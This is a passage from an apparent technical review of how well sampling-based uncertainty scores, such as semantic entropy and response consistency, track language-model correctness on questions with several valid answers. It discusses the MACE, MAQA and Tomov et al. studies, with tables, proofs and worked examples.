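| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 56.5 | 3.6 | −0.59 | −0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 52.6 | 17.5 | −0.82 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.1 | 73.2 | 7.9 | −0.85 | −0.81 |

Measured confidence falls more in the larger model of each family, but the families differ so much that size alone can't predict the drop. Qwen2.5-72B drops exactly as much as LLaMA-3.1-8B, a model a ninth of its size. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than either LLaMA model but drops about half as much as the 70B. In four of the smaller models, consistency rises slightly between one and two right answers before it falls.

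Confidence can fall much more steeply without making the ranking much worse. When the four kinds of question are mixed, the AUROC of consistency drops from 0.815 to 0.770 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, a loss of 0.045. The 70B model loses 0.049, even though its average confidence fell nearly three times as far. Anyone who uses the score only to decide which answers to check first would therefore notice little difference between the two models, but a fixed cut-off would cause more trouble with the 70B model.

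### Does the larger model know more answers?

Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models know more of the valid answers and therefore alternate among more of them. To test this, they define *knowledge coverage* as the number of semantic clusters among a model's 20 answers that have a total probability of at least 0.1. This cut-off removes more than 70% of LLaMA-3.1-70B's clusters, most of them rare or garbled. Larger models have higher coverage, and the gap widens as the number of right answers grows.

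The idea behind the measure is sensible. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) similarly distinguishes all the correct answers from those a particular model can produce. Its example is a question about *The Jungle Book* whose answer depends on which film the user means. A model that knows only the 2016 film can answer only "Scarlett Johansson", so the question is not ambiguous for that model. By the same reasoning, a question with six right answers is like a question with one for a model that knows only one of them.

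Coverage is a doubtful measure of knowledge, however, because it doesn't check whether the answers are right. A model that splits its answers among three wrong names can score 3. Coverage also overlaps with consistency, which it is meant to explain, because extra clusters of any size tend to lower consistency arithmetically.

The correlations in the table are also weaker evidence than they appear. They show whether questions with higher coverage have lower consistency, calculated separately for each number of right answers. This relates coverage to the level of confidence, not to how far it falls, although Wang and colleagues cite the correlations as confirming a strong association with the fall. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the correlation is close to zero at six right answers, where the explanation most depends on it. DeepSeek-V3 has the strongest correlation but only a moderate fall in confidence.

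For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the correlation is positive, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The cut-off may be responsible. When a weak model guesses, its answers may scatter so widely that no cluster reaches 0.1, which makes both coverage and consistency low. Both rise when the model does know something. If this is right, low coverage in a small model can mean either that it is guessing wildly or that it knows few answers.

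### Other evidence on size and variety

Kadavath and colleagues had reported the same problem in an appendix four years earlier. They drew 200 answers per question from models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and used the entropy of those answers to predict which questions each model could answer. On TriviaQA, the questions that the largest model got right had lower entropy on average. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, the AUROC fell as the models grew. The larger models solved harder problems and often wrote varied correct programs. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that entropy is not a robust sign of whether a model can answer a question, especially for larger models.

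They compute entropy over the text rather than its meaning and sum it over tokens, so longer programs get higher values, and harder problems tend to need longer programs. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because performance on HumanEval again got worse with size in a second test that removed the direct effect of length. In that test, they placed 30 sampled answers one after another in a single text and measured how improbable the tokens were on average.

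Studies disagree about whether larger models give more varied answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that, within a model family, the outputs of larger models generally vary more in meaning, both in code and in ordinary language. In *NoveltyBench* (2025), two of the smallest models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, gave the most varied answers, while models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4o averaged fewer than three distinct answers in ten tries. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) also found that size significantly reduces the diversity of the information models produce.

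Part of the disagreement may come from confusing what a model knows with what it tends to say. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model for answers one after another produced far more variety than asking in separate runs. With the best prompt, models covered more than 90% of the possible answers to a set of simple questions. Except for the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, they performed about equally well regardless of size. So on easy questions a small model may know nearly all the answers and still give only a few of them in separate runs.

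The physicist experiment described earlier supports the same conclusion. Kirsten and colleagues ran it with ten models and six professions, including chemists, poets and composers. In ten ordinary runs, Gemini 3 Flash gave an average of 1.9 different valid names and Qwen2.5-3B gave 4.0. When each new request excluded the names already given, Gemini produced an average of 88 valid names over 100 rounds and Qwen produced 26. Wang and colleagues measure coverage by counting frequent answers in repeated runs, which would probably have ranked Gemini below Qwen even though Gemini could produce more valid names.

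These results don't refute the pattern in MACE, because a request for a well-known physicist has a few famous candidates, while a request for someone who held a particular office between two dates usually has no obvious favourite. The results also suggest that both a model's size and the training it receives after learning from raw text matter. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), a survey of how 105 models choose among possible answers, distinct answers made up 71% of the responses from Hermes 4 and 24% of those from Llama 3.3, though both models have 70 billion parameters.

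### Newer models and ordinary questions

All nine models in MACE date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test on models released in 2026. Kirsten and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both released in December 2025, but they measured variety, not confidence. GPT-5.2 gave 2.2 different valid names in ten runs, compared with 3.5 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. If recent models keep giving the same favourite answer, their consistency may fall less than GPT-4o's did, at least on questions that have an obvious favourite.

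*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models but did not vary the number of right answers. Its mathematics shows a bias that probably affects MACE. Using the same samples to pick the most common answer and to measure how common it is gives a result that is too high on average. For example, a model that gives two valid answers equally often has a true consistency of 0.50, but the more common answer will make up about 0.59 of 20 samples on average. The bias is largest when the leading answers are nearly tied. Near-ties are more likely when several answers are right, so the real fall in consistency may be somewhat larger than the measured one.

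MACE's questions are also narrower than the ones people usually ask. They are all in English, follow a handful of templates and call for a short factual answer. Wang and colleagues chose this format to keep differences in wording from affecting the results, and they list it among the study's limitations. The format also forces the model to pick one answer. A chatbot asked what to take for a headache may mention both acetaminophen and ibuprofen every time, so its replies would agree. Measured confidence could fall less for such questions, or the fall could be harder to measure because two replies may share some suggestions but not others.

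## Can the spread of answers alone show whether the model knows?

The MACE results cover only existing scores, so they don't rule out a better formula that could use the same samples to separate a model that knows six answers from one that is guessing. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) argues that no such formula exists. The January 2026 version combines short proofs with a test on about 3,000 questions. The proofs hold, but the test is harder to interpret because it defines knowledge as matching how often each right answer appears in Wikipedia.

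### The true distribution and the model's

The analysis compares the model's answer distribution, $p$, with the true answer distribution, $p^*$, over the same semantic clusters. The true distribution divides a total probability of 1 among the right answers, not necessarily equally, and gives every wrong answer 0. For "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?", $p^*$ assigns all the probability to insulin. For "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?", it divides the probability among metformin, sulfonylureas, DPP-4 inhibitors and others.

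Cross-entropy measures how improbable the model finds answers drawn from $p^*$. It splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ depends only on the question, and Tomov and colleagues call it aleatoric uncertainty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p) = \sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$, is 0 when the model's shares equal the true ones and grows as the shares move apart. Tomov and colleagues call it epistemic uncertainty, assuming that the model could represent $p^*$ exactly, so that more training could in principle reduce it to 0.

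One of their questions asks for a component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs. They set $p^*$ at 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen, which gives an aleatoric part of 1.09 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). A model that gives the three answers equally often has a divergence of only 0.004, while one that answers "heat" 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly has a divergence of 0.48, even though both models are always right.

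### Why entropy works when one answer is right

When a question has a single right answer $y^*$, the divergence reduces to $-\ln p(y^*)$. It is 0.11 if the model gives the right answer 90% of the time and 2.30 if it does so 10% of the time. Tomov and colleagues prove two theorems that relate this quantity to entropy.

Theorem 3.1 covers high entropy. If a model spreads its answers widely, no answer, including the right one, has a high probability. With four equally likely answers, the right one has a probability of at most 0.25, so the divergence is at least 1.39. An uneven spread also gives a lower bound. With four clusters and an entropy of at least 1, the most likely answer has a probability of at most about 0.67, so the divergence is at least 0.40.

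Low entropy doesn't give such certainty, because the model may put most of its probability on a wrong answer. Suppose the entropy is no higher than 0.33, the value for nine answers of "Paris" and one of "Lyon". The top answer then has a probability of at least 0.9. The divergence is at most 0.11 if that answer is right and at least 2.30 if it is wrong, but $p$ alone doesn't show whether it is right.

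Theorem 3.2 avoids this problem by using the model's average divergence. Each confident mistake has a divergence of at least 2.30, so a model with a low average can't make many of them. If the average is 0.3 and the entropy is this low on 80% of questions, the divergence must be 0.11 or less on at least 83% of those low-entropy questions. If the average is 2, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore weaker on hard questions, and it doesn't rule out the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

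### Why the link breaks when several are right

The argument for high entropy assumed that $p^*$ puts all its probability on one answer. Without that assumption, a wide spread of answers may match $p^*$.

Proposition 3.3 makes this precise for any answer distribution $p$ over $K$ clusters. If $p^*$ equals $p$, the divergence is 0. If $p^*$ instead puts all its probability on the answer the model gives least often, the divergence is at least $\ln K$, because the smallest of $K$ probabilities can't exceed $1/K$. Suppose a model answers the diabetes question with metformin 70% of the time, sulfonylureas 20% and DPP-4 inhibitors 10%. Its divergence is 0 if those are the true shares and 2.30 if DPP-4 inhibitors are the only right answer. Entropy, response consistency and anything else computed only from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are the same in both cases. Statisticians call the divergence non-identifiable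 because the answer distribution alone doesn't determine it. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes a similar point about likelihood scores, which can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by themselves.

The proposition rules out a score that is always correct, but a score based on the spread can still be useful. Suppose a question has one right answer and the model's two answers have shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.11 if the more common answer is right and 2.30 if the other one is. Entropy still does well on trivia because models are usually right when they are this consistent. How much worse it does on questions with several right answers depends on how often the confusing cases occur, which can only be measured by experiment.

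The conclusion also holds if we measure knowledge by the probability of a valid answer instead of by divergence. In the Danube example, we can't calculate that probability from the four equal shares alone.

Tomov and colleagues argue that the difficulty comes from not knowing how many answers are right, rather than from the number itself. If a user knew that a question had four equally good answers, entropy would be informative again, but higher entropy would be the better sign. A model that gave all four equally often would have a divergence of 0, while one that gave a single answer 97% of the time and each of the others 1% would have a divergence of 2.08. Several of the proposed repairs therefore add information about the question.

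### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble is a group of models that answer the same question. A traditional measure of epistemic uncertainty is how much they disagree with one another, after subtracting the variation within each model's own answers. If $\bar p$ is the average of the models' answer distributions, the measure is

$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \text{average of } H(p_i)$$

where MI stands for mutual information. It can't exceed $H(\bar p)$. With one right answer, strong disagreement therefore implies a high entropy for the average, and by Theorem 3.1 the average must then give the right answer a low probability.

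Suppose that one model always answers "heat" to the fire question, another always "fuel" and a third always "oxygen". Each has an entropy of 0, while their average has an entropy of 1.10, so the mutual information is 1.10, the highest value possible with three models. If the true shares are equal, the average matches them exactly, so its divergence is 0. But each model on its own is very far from an even split, even though it never gives a wrong answer.

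Disagreement between models helps in some cases. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) pooled several question sets and found that when one model's answers hardly varied, other models disagreed with it more when it was wrong than when it was right. This difference shrank as the model's answers varied more. Comparing models therefore seems most useful for catching mistakes that one model repeats, where entropy is near zero, and less useful for interpreting a wide spread of answers.

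### Counting right answers in Wikipedia

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed an estimate of $p^*$. They took questions from two existing datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and had GPT-4.1 mini reword each one to ask for a single answer. For example, "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

They then divided the English Wikipedia into about 65 million short passages and searched for those containing both a keyword from the question and one of the listed answers. A passage that mentions both Apple and Steve Jobs may call him the company's chief executive without saying that he founded it, so they had Gemma 3 12B check whether each passage stated the fact being asked about. Each answer's share of the confirmed passages became its probability in $p^*$. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for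 fuel and 25 for oxygen. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so $p^*$ is (0.67, 0.33).

They dropped a question if any of its listed answers had no confirmed passage. This left 468 questions in the new version of MAQA, called MAQA\*, and 2,553 in AmbigQA\*. The average entropy of $p^*$ is 1.11 nats in MAQA\* and 0.64 in AmbigQA\*.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each in a base version trained only to continue text and a version tuned to follow instructions. They estimated $p$ from thirty answers per question. The divergence is infinite if the model never gives one of the correct answers in $p^*$, so they assigned a probability of 0.01 to any such answer missing from the sample.

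### How well the scores tracked the divergence

The study measured success by concordance, the chance that a score ranks the question with the larger divergence above the one with the smaller. The scale is the same as for AUROC, but the score has to rank amounts of divergence instead of separating right answers from wrong ones. For comparison, the researchers ran the same scores on TriviaQA, which they treated as having one right answer per question. The table gives the lowest and highest result across the models, or across two ensembles in the case of mutual information:

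| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| One minus the probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR, which weights words and answers by relevance | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
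| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Iterative prompting puts a proposed answer into the prompt and measures how much it changes the model's next answer. The method was designed for questions with several answers, but it did little better here than semantic entropy.

Tomov and colleagues describe the results as close to random, which is accurate for MAQA\* but too strong for AmbigQA\*. They also tried an easier task, separating questions with a divergence above 0.41 from the rest. With the base version of Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.78 on AmbigQA\* and 0.54 on MAQA\*. They attribute the higher figure to the many AmbigQA\* questions where one answer dominates and $p^*$ has almost no entropy.

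The comparison with TriviaQA is imperfect because about 16% of TriviaQA's questions are ambiguous, according to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026). But this can't account for a gap as large as the one between TriviaQA and MAQA\*.

The probes are small models trained to predict the divergence from a language model's internal activity just before it began its answer. Tomov and colleagues conclude that the internal activity doesn't reveal more than $p$ does. On MAQA\*, however, the linear probe beat semantic entropy for all six models, by 0.04 to 0.07. MAQA\* also has only 468 questions, about 312 of which were available to train each probe, so a larger set might give better results.

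When the researchers sorted questions by the entropy of $p^*$, concordance fell as the entropy rose. For the most ambiguous questions, the sampling scores and the ensemble did worse than chance, so low entropy in the model's answers went with high divergence from $p^*$. The theory predicts this reversal, because when $p^*$ is spread over many answers, a model that keeps giving one of them is far from $p^*$, whether or not that answer is right.

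As Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA, where questions have one correct answer, but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*, where they have several. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often know none of the answers and guess widely, so a wide spread still indicates ignorance. This fits the MACE finding that consistency falls further in larger models as the number of correct answers grows. But on AmbigQA\*, model size made almost no difference.

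### A model that always says Elsa

Suppose a model answers the *Frozen* question with Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1%. It is always right. Its divergence from the Wikipedia shares is

$$0.67\ln\frac{0.67}{0.99} + 0.33\ln\frac{0.33}{0.01} \approx 0.89$$

By the study's definition, it therefore has 0.89 nats of epistemic uncertainty, about as much as a model that answers a trivia question correctly 41% of the time.

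The reason becomes clear if the divergence is separated into two parts. Let $v$ again be the probability of a valid answer, and let $q$ be the model's shares among the valid answers alone. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p) = -\ln v + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)$$

The term $-\ln v$ measures how often the model is wrong. The other term measures how far its right answers depart from the true proportions. For the model that nearly always answers Elsa, $v$ is 1, so the whole 0.89 comes from the proportions. A model that is wrong 59% of the time but splits its right answers 67 to 33 has the same total, even though someone who only wants the name of a princess should strongly prefer the first model.

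The size of the penalty also depends on an arbitrary minimum probability. If a model says Elsa in all 30 samples, the study still gives Anna a probability of 0.01. Lowering that minimum to 0.001 would raise the divergence to 1.65 without any change in the model's answers.

The instruction-tuned models often behave like this. Tomov and colleagues found that these models' entropy was zero on most questions, even those with several right answers, and that their average divergence was substantially higher than that of the base models. They treat this as a failure to represent a meaningful distribution, so by their definition, instruction tuning made the models less knowledgeable. More likely, tuning strengthened the preference for one answer, like Llama 4's preference for Stephen Hawking.

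### Is frequency in text the right standard?

Tomov and colleagues defend the Wikipedia counts as a stand-in for the text models train on. They cite earlier findings that models do better on facts that appear often in training data and that the probabilities of models' answers correlate with those frequencies. In their own data, the average divergence was lower for questions with higher counts. They also argue that an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the distribution of its training text, so the target should come from that text. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach this limit.

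They checked the counts by repeating them with two much larger collections of text, RedPajama and the Pile, and got similar shares. For the base version of Gemma 3 12B, the concordance of semantic entropy on MAQA\* was 0.55 with Wikipedia, 0.55 with RedPajama and 0.53 with the Pile, although the Pile version had only 120 questions. They also treated each $p^*$ as uncertain, because some of the counts were small. The less they trusted the counts, the lower the concordance, down to 0.50 on MAQA\*.

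These checks show that the researchers measured frequency consistently, but not that frequency is the right target. Elsa appears twice as often as Anna in the confirmed passages, though Anna is just as correct. In the diabetes example, a doctor would choose a drug based on the patient's kidney function and other illnesses, not on how often Wikipedia mentions it.

Tomov and colleagues argue that correctness is no longer a yes-or-no matter when a question has several answers. This is true if the question asks how likely each outcome is. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also scores models by divergence from a true distribution, but it uses simulated cases in which the exact probabilities are known. In one case, the model has to estimate a company's chance of defaulting on its debt within a year, which is 12.3%. An estimate of 1% would be badly wrong. But "Name one princess"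 doesn't ask for a probability. Any correct name fully answers it, so an answer is still either right or wrong.

Three of the same researchers later took a different approach to underspecified questions in *What Is a Clarification?* (October 2026). The paper describes what a model knows as the set of right answers to which it gives more than a negligible probability. A model that answers Elsa 90% of the time and Anna 10% would count as knowing both, and so would one that splits them 67 to 33. The divergence would be 0.20 for the first model and 0 for the second. The set requires a cut-off for what is negligible, but it doesn't penalise a model for giving one right answer much more often than another.

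### Scoring answers as right or wrong

If the divergence partly measures the wrong thing, the near-random results may overstate the problem for users who only want a valid answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) also starts from MAQA questions but counts an answer as right if it matches any valid one. It includes the tuned versions of the three models in Tomov and colleagues' study, plus Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1.

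The study has 539 pairs of matched questions. In each pair, one question has a single right answer and the other accepts several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." GPT-5 rewrote the questions and people checked every one. The researchers then measured how well 16 scores helped to discard wrong answers before right ones, on a scale where 0 is discarding at random and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the five models, four of the scores changed as follows:

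| Score | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 |
| Consistency | 0.511 | 0.386 |
| Number of semantic clusters | 0.448 | 0.302 |
| Stated confidence, from a second prompt | 0.611 | 0.262 |

Semantic entropy's score falls by about a quarter but remains clearly better than discarding at random. This score is on a different scale from concordance, and the questions only partly overlap, so the figures don't show exactly how much the choice of target matters. But they suggest that much of the collapse on MAQA\* comes from requiring models to match the proportions in Wikipedia. The MACE results also suggest this, since semantic entropy stayed well above chance there.

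The loss may be greater when the question itself is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that the error rate rose sharply with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but changed little on highly ambiguous ones. They too accepted any listed answer as right. One of their examples asks what it is called "when you mix up the letters of a word", and the listed answers are "dyslexia" and "anagram". A model that alternates between the two may know both facts and be unsure only which one the user means.

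### What researchers say semantic entropy measures

Tomov and colleagues treat semantic entropy as an attempt to estimate epistemic uncertainty, because people use it to find errors. Other researchers use the opposite label. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, split the total uncertainty this way:

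$$H(p) + \text{average of } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)$$

Here $\tilde p$ ranges over the other models that the training data could plausibly have produced. The paper calls the average divergence epistemic uncertainty and $H(p)$ aleatoric uncertainty, and $H(p)$ is exactly semantic entropy.

The two schemes disagree because Tomov and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the true distribution, while Aichberger and colleagues use the entropy of the model's own distribution. Suppose a model asked for a country's capital guesses evenly among three cities, one of which is right. Tomov and colleagues would assign it 0 aleatoric uncertainty and 1.10 nats of epistemic uncertainty. Aichberger and colleagues would count the same 1.10 nats as aleatoric. They would expect the model's ignorance to appear in the epistemic term, but they note that this term is particularly hard to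 estimate for models with billions of parameters.

In *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, Park and Cho (2025) adopt the same scheme and illustrate it with the request "Name one way to measure the Hubble constant", the rate at which the universe is expanding. A model may suggest observing exploding stars in one run and the delayed light of distant quasars in another. Both methods are valid, so they argue that the variation doesn't show a lack of knowledge. Their example of real ignorance is a model that proposes tracking moonlight reflected off asteroids. But that answer would form another semantic cluster and raise the same entropy, so entropy labeled aleatoric can still reflect ignorance.

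Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) also say in *Semantic Energy* that semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. Their reason is that a model can repeat one wrong answer and have an entropy of 0. This shows that entropy can miss a model's ignorance, but not that ignorance never contributes to entropy.

Some researchers don't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues describe the entropy of a model's output as its total uncertainty and don't measure the epistemic part because doing so takes too much computation. In *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024), Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues assume that both kinds are present and measure them together, since both contribute to errors.

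In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) compare a model's answers under different interpretations of the question. They call the variation between interpretations aleatoric and the variation that remains within each one epistemic. This works for the *Jungle Book* question, because naming the film settles the answer. The Danube request has only one sensible interpretation, so the method would label variation among correct countries as epistemic.

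The disagreement extends beyond language models. In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) describe a case where only two models remain plausible and each is certain of a different outcome. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its highest if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still plausible. Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, regard the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as contradictory and propose replacing it. For multi-answer questions, we can avoid the dispute by using the probability of a valid answer, which can be defined without deciding which part of the spread is aleatoric.

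## Why do some studies find that agreement between answers still works?

In *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) found that agreement between repeated answers predicted correctness about as well on questions with several right answers as on questions with one. Tomov and colleagues later used some of the same questions and found semantic entropy barely better than chance. Part of the explanation is that MAQA asks for all the right answers at once, whereas Tomov and colleagues reworded its questions to ask for just one.

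### What MAQA tested

MAQA (Multi-Answer Question Answering) has 2,042 questions, each with a finite set of two or more right answers. Of these, 642 are about world knowledge, such as who judged the first season of the television show *Britain's Got Talent*. Fifty of those average 33 answers each. The 400 mathematics questions have about seven answers each, often all the whole numbers that meet some condition. Each of the 1,000 commonsense questions lists 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions, and the task is to pick the ones whose answer is "true". The researchers tried to remove ambiguous questions, so a question should have several answers because of what it asks for, not because its meaning is unclear.

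They tested five confidence scores. Three use the model's probabilities for the first token of each item in a single list: the probability of the likeliest token, its lead over the second likeliest, and the entropy over all tokens. This is not semantic entropy, which compares meanings across several runs. The fourth is stated confidence. The fifth is response consistency, which Yang and colleagues calculated by comparing $m = 5$ replies in pairs and averaging their similarity:

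$$\text{consistency} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sim}(r_i, r_j)$$

For lists, the similarity depends on how many items two replies share. The researchers tested the token scores on six open models from the Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Mistral families, and the other two scores on three of those models plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For comparison, they ran the same scores on 4,897 single-answer questions from existing sets. The average AUROCs were:

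| Score and task | One right answer | Several right answers | Both kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, world knowledge | 0.749 | 0.682 | 0.705 |
| Entropy, mathematics | 0.631 | 0.613 | 0.620 |
| Entropy, commonsense | 0.613 | 0.541 | 0.569 |
| Consistency, world knowledge | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.801 |
| Consistency, mathematics | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.916 |
| Consistency, commonsense | 0.645 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
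| Consistency, all three tasks | 0.787 | 0.781 | 0.768 |
| Stated confidence, all three tasks | 0.624 | 0.594 | 0.603 |

Entropy loses more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing on world knowledge, so that result does not contradict the studies that found a decline. Consistency loses almost nothing overall, and that result does contradict them.

The averages hide large exceptions. On world knowledge, the AUROC of consistency fell from 0.816 to 0.621 for Qwen1.5-7B but rose from 0.758 to 0.850 for Mistral 7B. Without Qwen, the average would have risen from 0.808 to 0.830. Qwen's result on the mixed set, 0.811, doesn't show the drop because single-answer questions outnumber the others there by two to one.

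GPT-4 shows the opposite pattern. The AUROC of its consistency was 0.789 on single-answer world knowledge and 0.774 on the lists, but only 0.713 on the two together. On commonsense, the mixture lowered it from above 0.71 to 0.607. As in MACE, pooling questions with different typical levels of agreement can lower the AUROC, even below its value for either kind alone. Suppose right answers score 0.9 and wrong ones 0.5 on single-answer questions, while right answers score 0.4 and wrong ones 0.2 on the others. The AUROC is a perfect 1 within each group but 0.75 in an equal mixture, because a right answer at 0.4 ranks below a wrong one at 0.5.

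The single-answer questions also differ from the MAQA questions in more than the number of correct answers. In the commonsense task, the model judges one yes-or-no question in the single-answer set and up to fifteen in MAQA. The single-answer world-knowledge questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a finding that more than half of such queries are ambiguous. This ambiguity may have lowered the single-answer results and made the loss on MAQA look smaller than it was.

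### "Name one" and "name all"

The fire triangle shows why the wording matters. Suppose one model knows that a fire needs heat, fuel and oxygen, while another is guessing. Each model answers both versions of the question three times. The agreement between two lists is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items across both.

| | "Name one" | Agreement | "Name all three" | Agreement |
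|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed model | heat; fuel; oxygen | 0 | heat, fuel, oxygen every time | 1 |
| Guessing model | smoke; wind; ash | 0 | smoke, wind, sparks; wind, ash, heat; sparks, smoke, ash | 0.30 |

Agreement clearly separates the models only when the question asks for all three components instead of one. If only a complete list counts as correct, the question again has a single right answer, apart from the order of the items. A model whose lists differ in content must then be wrong some of the time. Tomov and colleagues note that asking for all the answers together needs a different framework from theirs, which treats each answer as a separate outcome. Their framework can be adapted by treating each whole list as an outcome. The true distribution then puts all its probability on the complete list, and their theorem about high entropy applies again.

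Their warning about low entropy applies too, because a model that always answers "heat, fuel, smoke" has perfect agreement between its answers. Similarly, when Llama 3 8B listed the Ivy League universities, some of its lists had seven correct names but gave "Cornerstone" instead of Cornell. The consistency was high, at 0.83, which was reasonable for the lists as a whole but didn't help identify the wrong item. Agreement was more useful when the model tried to name the actresses who voiced the muses in Disney's *Hercules*. The names changed from list to list, the consistency was 0.19, and on average only 4% of each list was right.

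MAQA's scoring does not require a complete list. For consistency and stated confidence, Yang and colleagues counted a list as right if more than half of its items were correct, even if it left out other correct answers. They used this threshold because too few lists were free of errors. Under this rule, any selection from the three components is a perfect answer to the fire question, which makes seven perfect answers. If a model lists heat and fuel in one run and only oxygen in the next, both answers are right, but their agreement is 0.

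So the wording makes agreement meaningful again only if models give as complete a list as they can, and they apparently do. With Llama 3 8B, consistency also predicted recall, the share of the right answers that a list includes. The AUROC was 0.845 on the ordinary world-knowledge questions and 0.901 on the fifty questions with long answer lists.

None of these studies tests both wordings on the same models. *Why Don't You Know?* comes closest, since its "name one" questions come from MAQA. In that study, consistency's advantage over discarding answers at random was about 24% smaller on "name one" questions than on single-answer questions. In MAQA, the corresponding drop in its advantage over guessing was about 7%. The two studies use different measures, models and controls, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is in the expected direction. Not every score in *Why Don't You Know?*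 did worse on the "name one" questions. Seven of the 16 did slightly better with Qwen2.5 14B, as did four with Llama 3.1 8B. A smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which reason before answering, also found an overall decline.

### Probabilities inside a list

Asking for a list doesn't remove all the harmless variety, because the model can still choose any of the valid answers as its first item, which affects the token scores. Yang and colleagues found that the probability of the most likely token fell as the number of right answers rose, even when the item was correct.

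However, the total probability of the five most likely tokens stayed about the same, averaged over correct items from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For example, when Mistral 7B listed countries on the Mediterranean, it divided its probability among names such as Italy, Spain and Greece, while the fifth most likely token had a probability below 0.001. Yang and colleagues conclude that models prioritize candidates internally and consider only a few at a time, which would explain why entropy remains informative.

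The steady total fits the idea that probability moves from one valid answer to others. It doesn't prove this, because the sum seems to include the five most likely tokens whether or not each begins a valid answer. A model that splits its probability among two right countries and three wrong ones could have the same total as one that splits it among five right ones.

A second experiment gives better evidence that freedom of choice affects the score. The researchers told Llama 3 8B to list the most probable and common answers first. On the fifty questions with long lists, the AUROC of entropy rose from 0.601 to 0.786. On the other world-knowledge questions, which leave less choice, it rose only from 0.730 to 0.749. A fixed order leaves fewer acceptable candidates for each place in the list, so high entropy becomes a better sign that the model is unsure. It may also move the guesses to the end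 of the list, where they are easier to spot.

Entropy had a different problem in the reasoning tasks, where the models worked through each question before answering. Some models then gave their chosen tokens an average probability above 0.9, and this confidence grew after the first item in the list. Because entropy varied so little, it was only slightly better than chance on the commonsense lists.

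### When the question is ambiguous

Yang and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA, where a question may have several answers because people can interpret it in different ways. The AUROC of entropy fell only from 0.786 on questions with one answer to 0.762 on those with several, and the AUROC of consistency did not fall. In the main test, the AUROC of entropy on world knowledge fell from 0.810 to 0.701.

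Ambiguity probably does little harm to agreement in these studies because the model answers only one reading of the question. When asked which religion has the highest population in Africa, and told that there were several answers, it replied "Christians" and "Christiany". But when asked for the original members of the Traveling Wilburys, a rock group, it listed five musicians.

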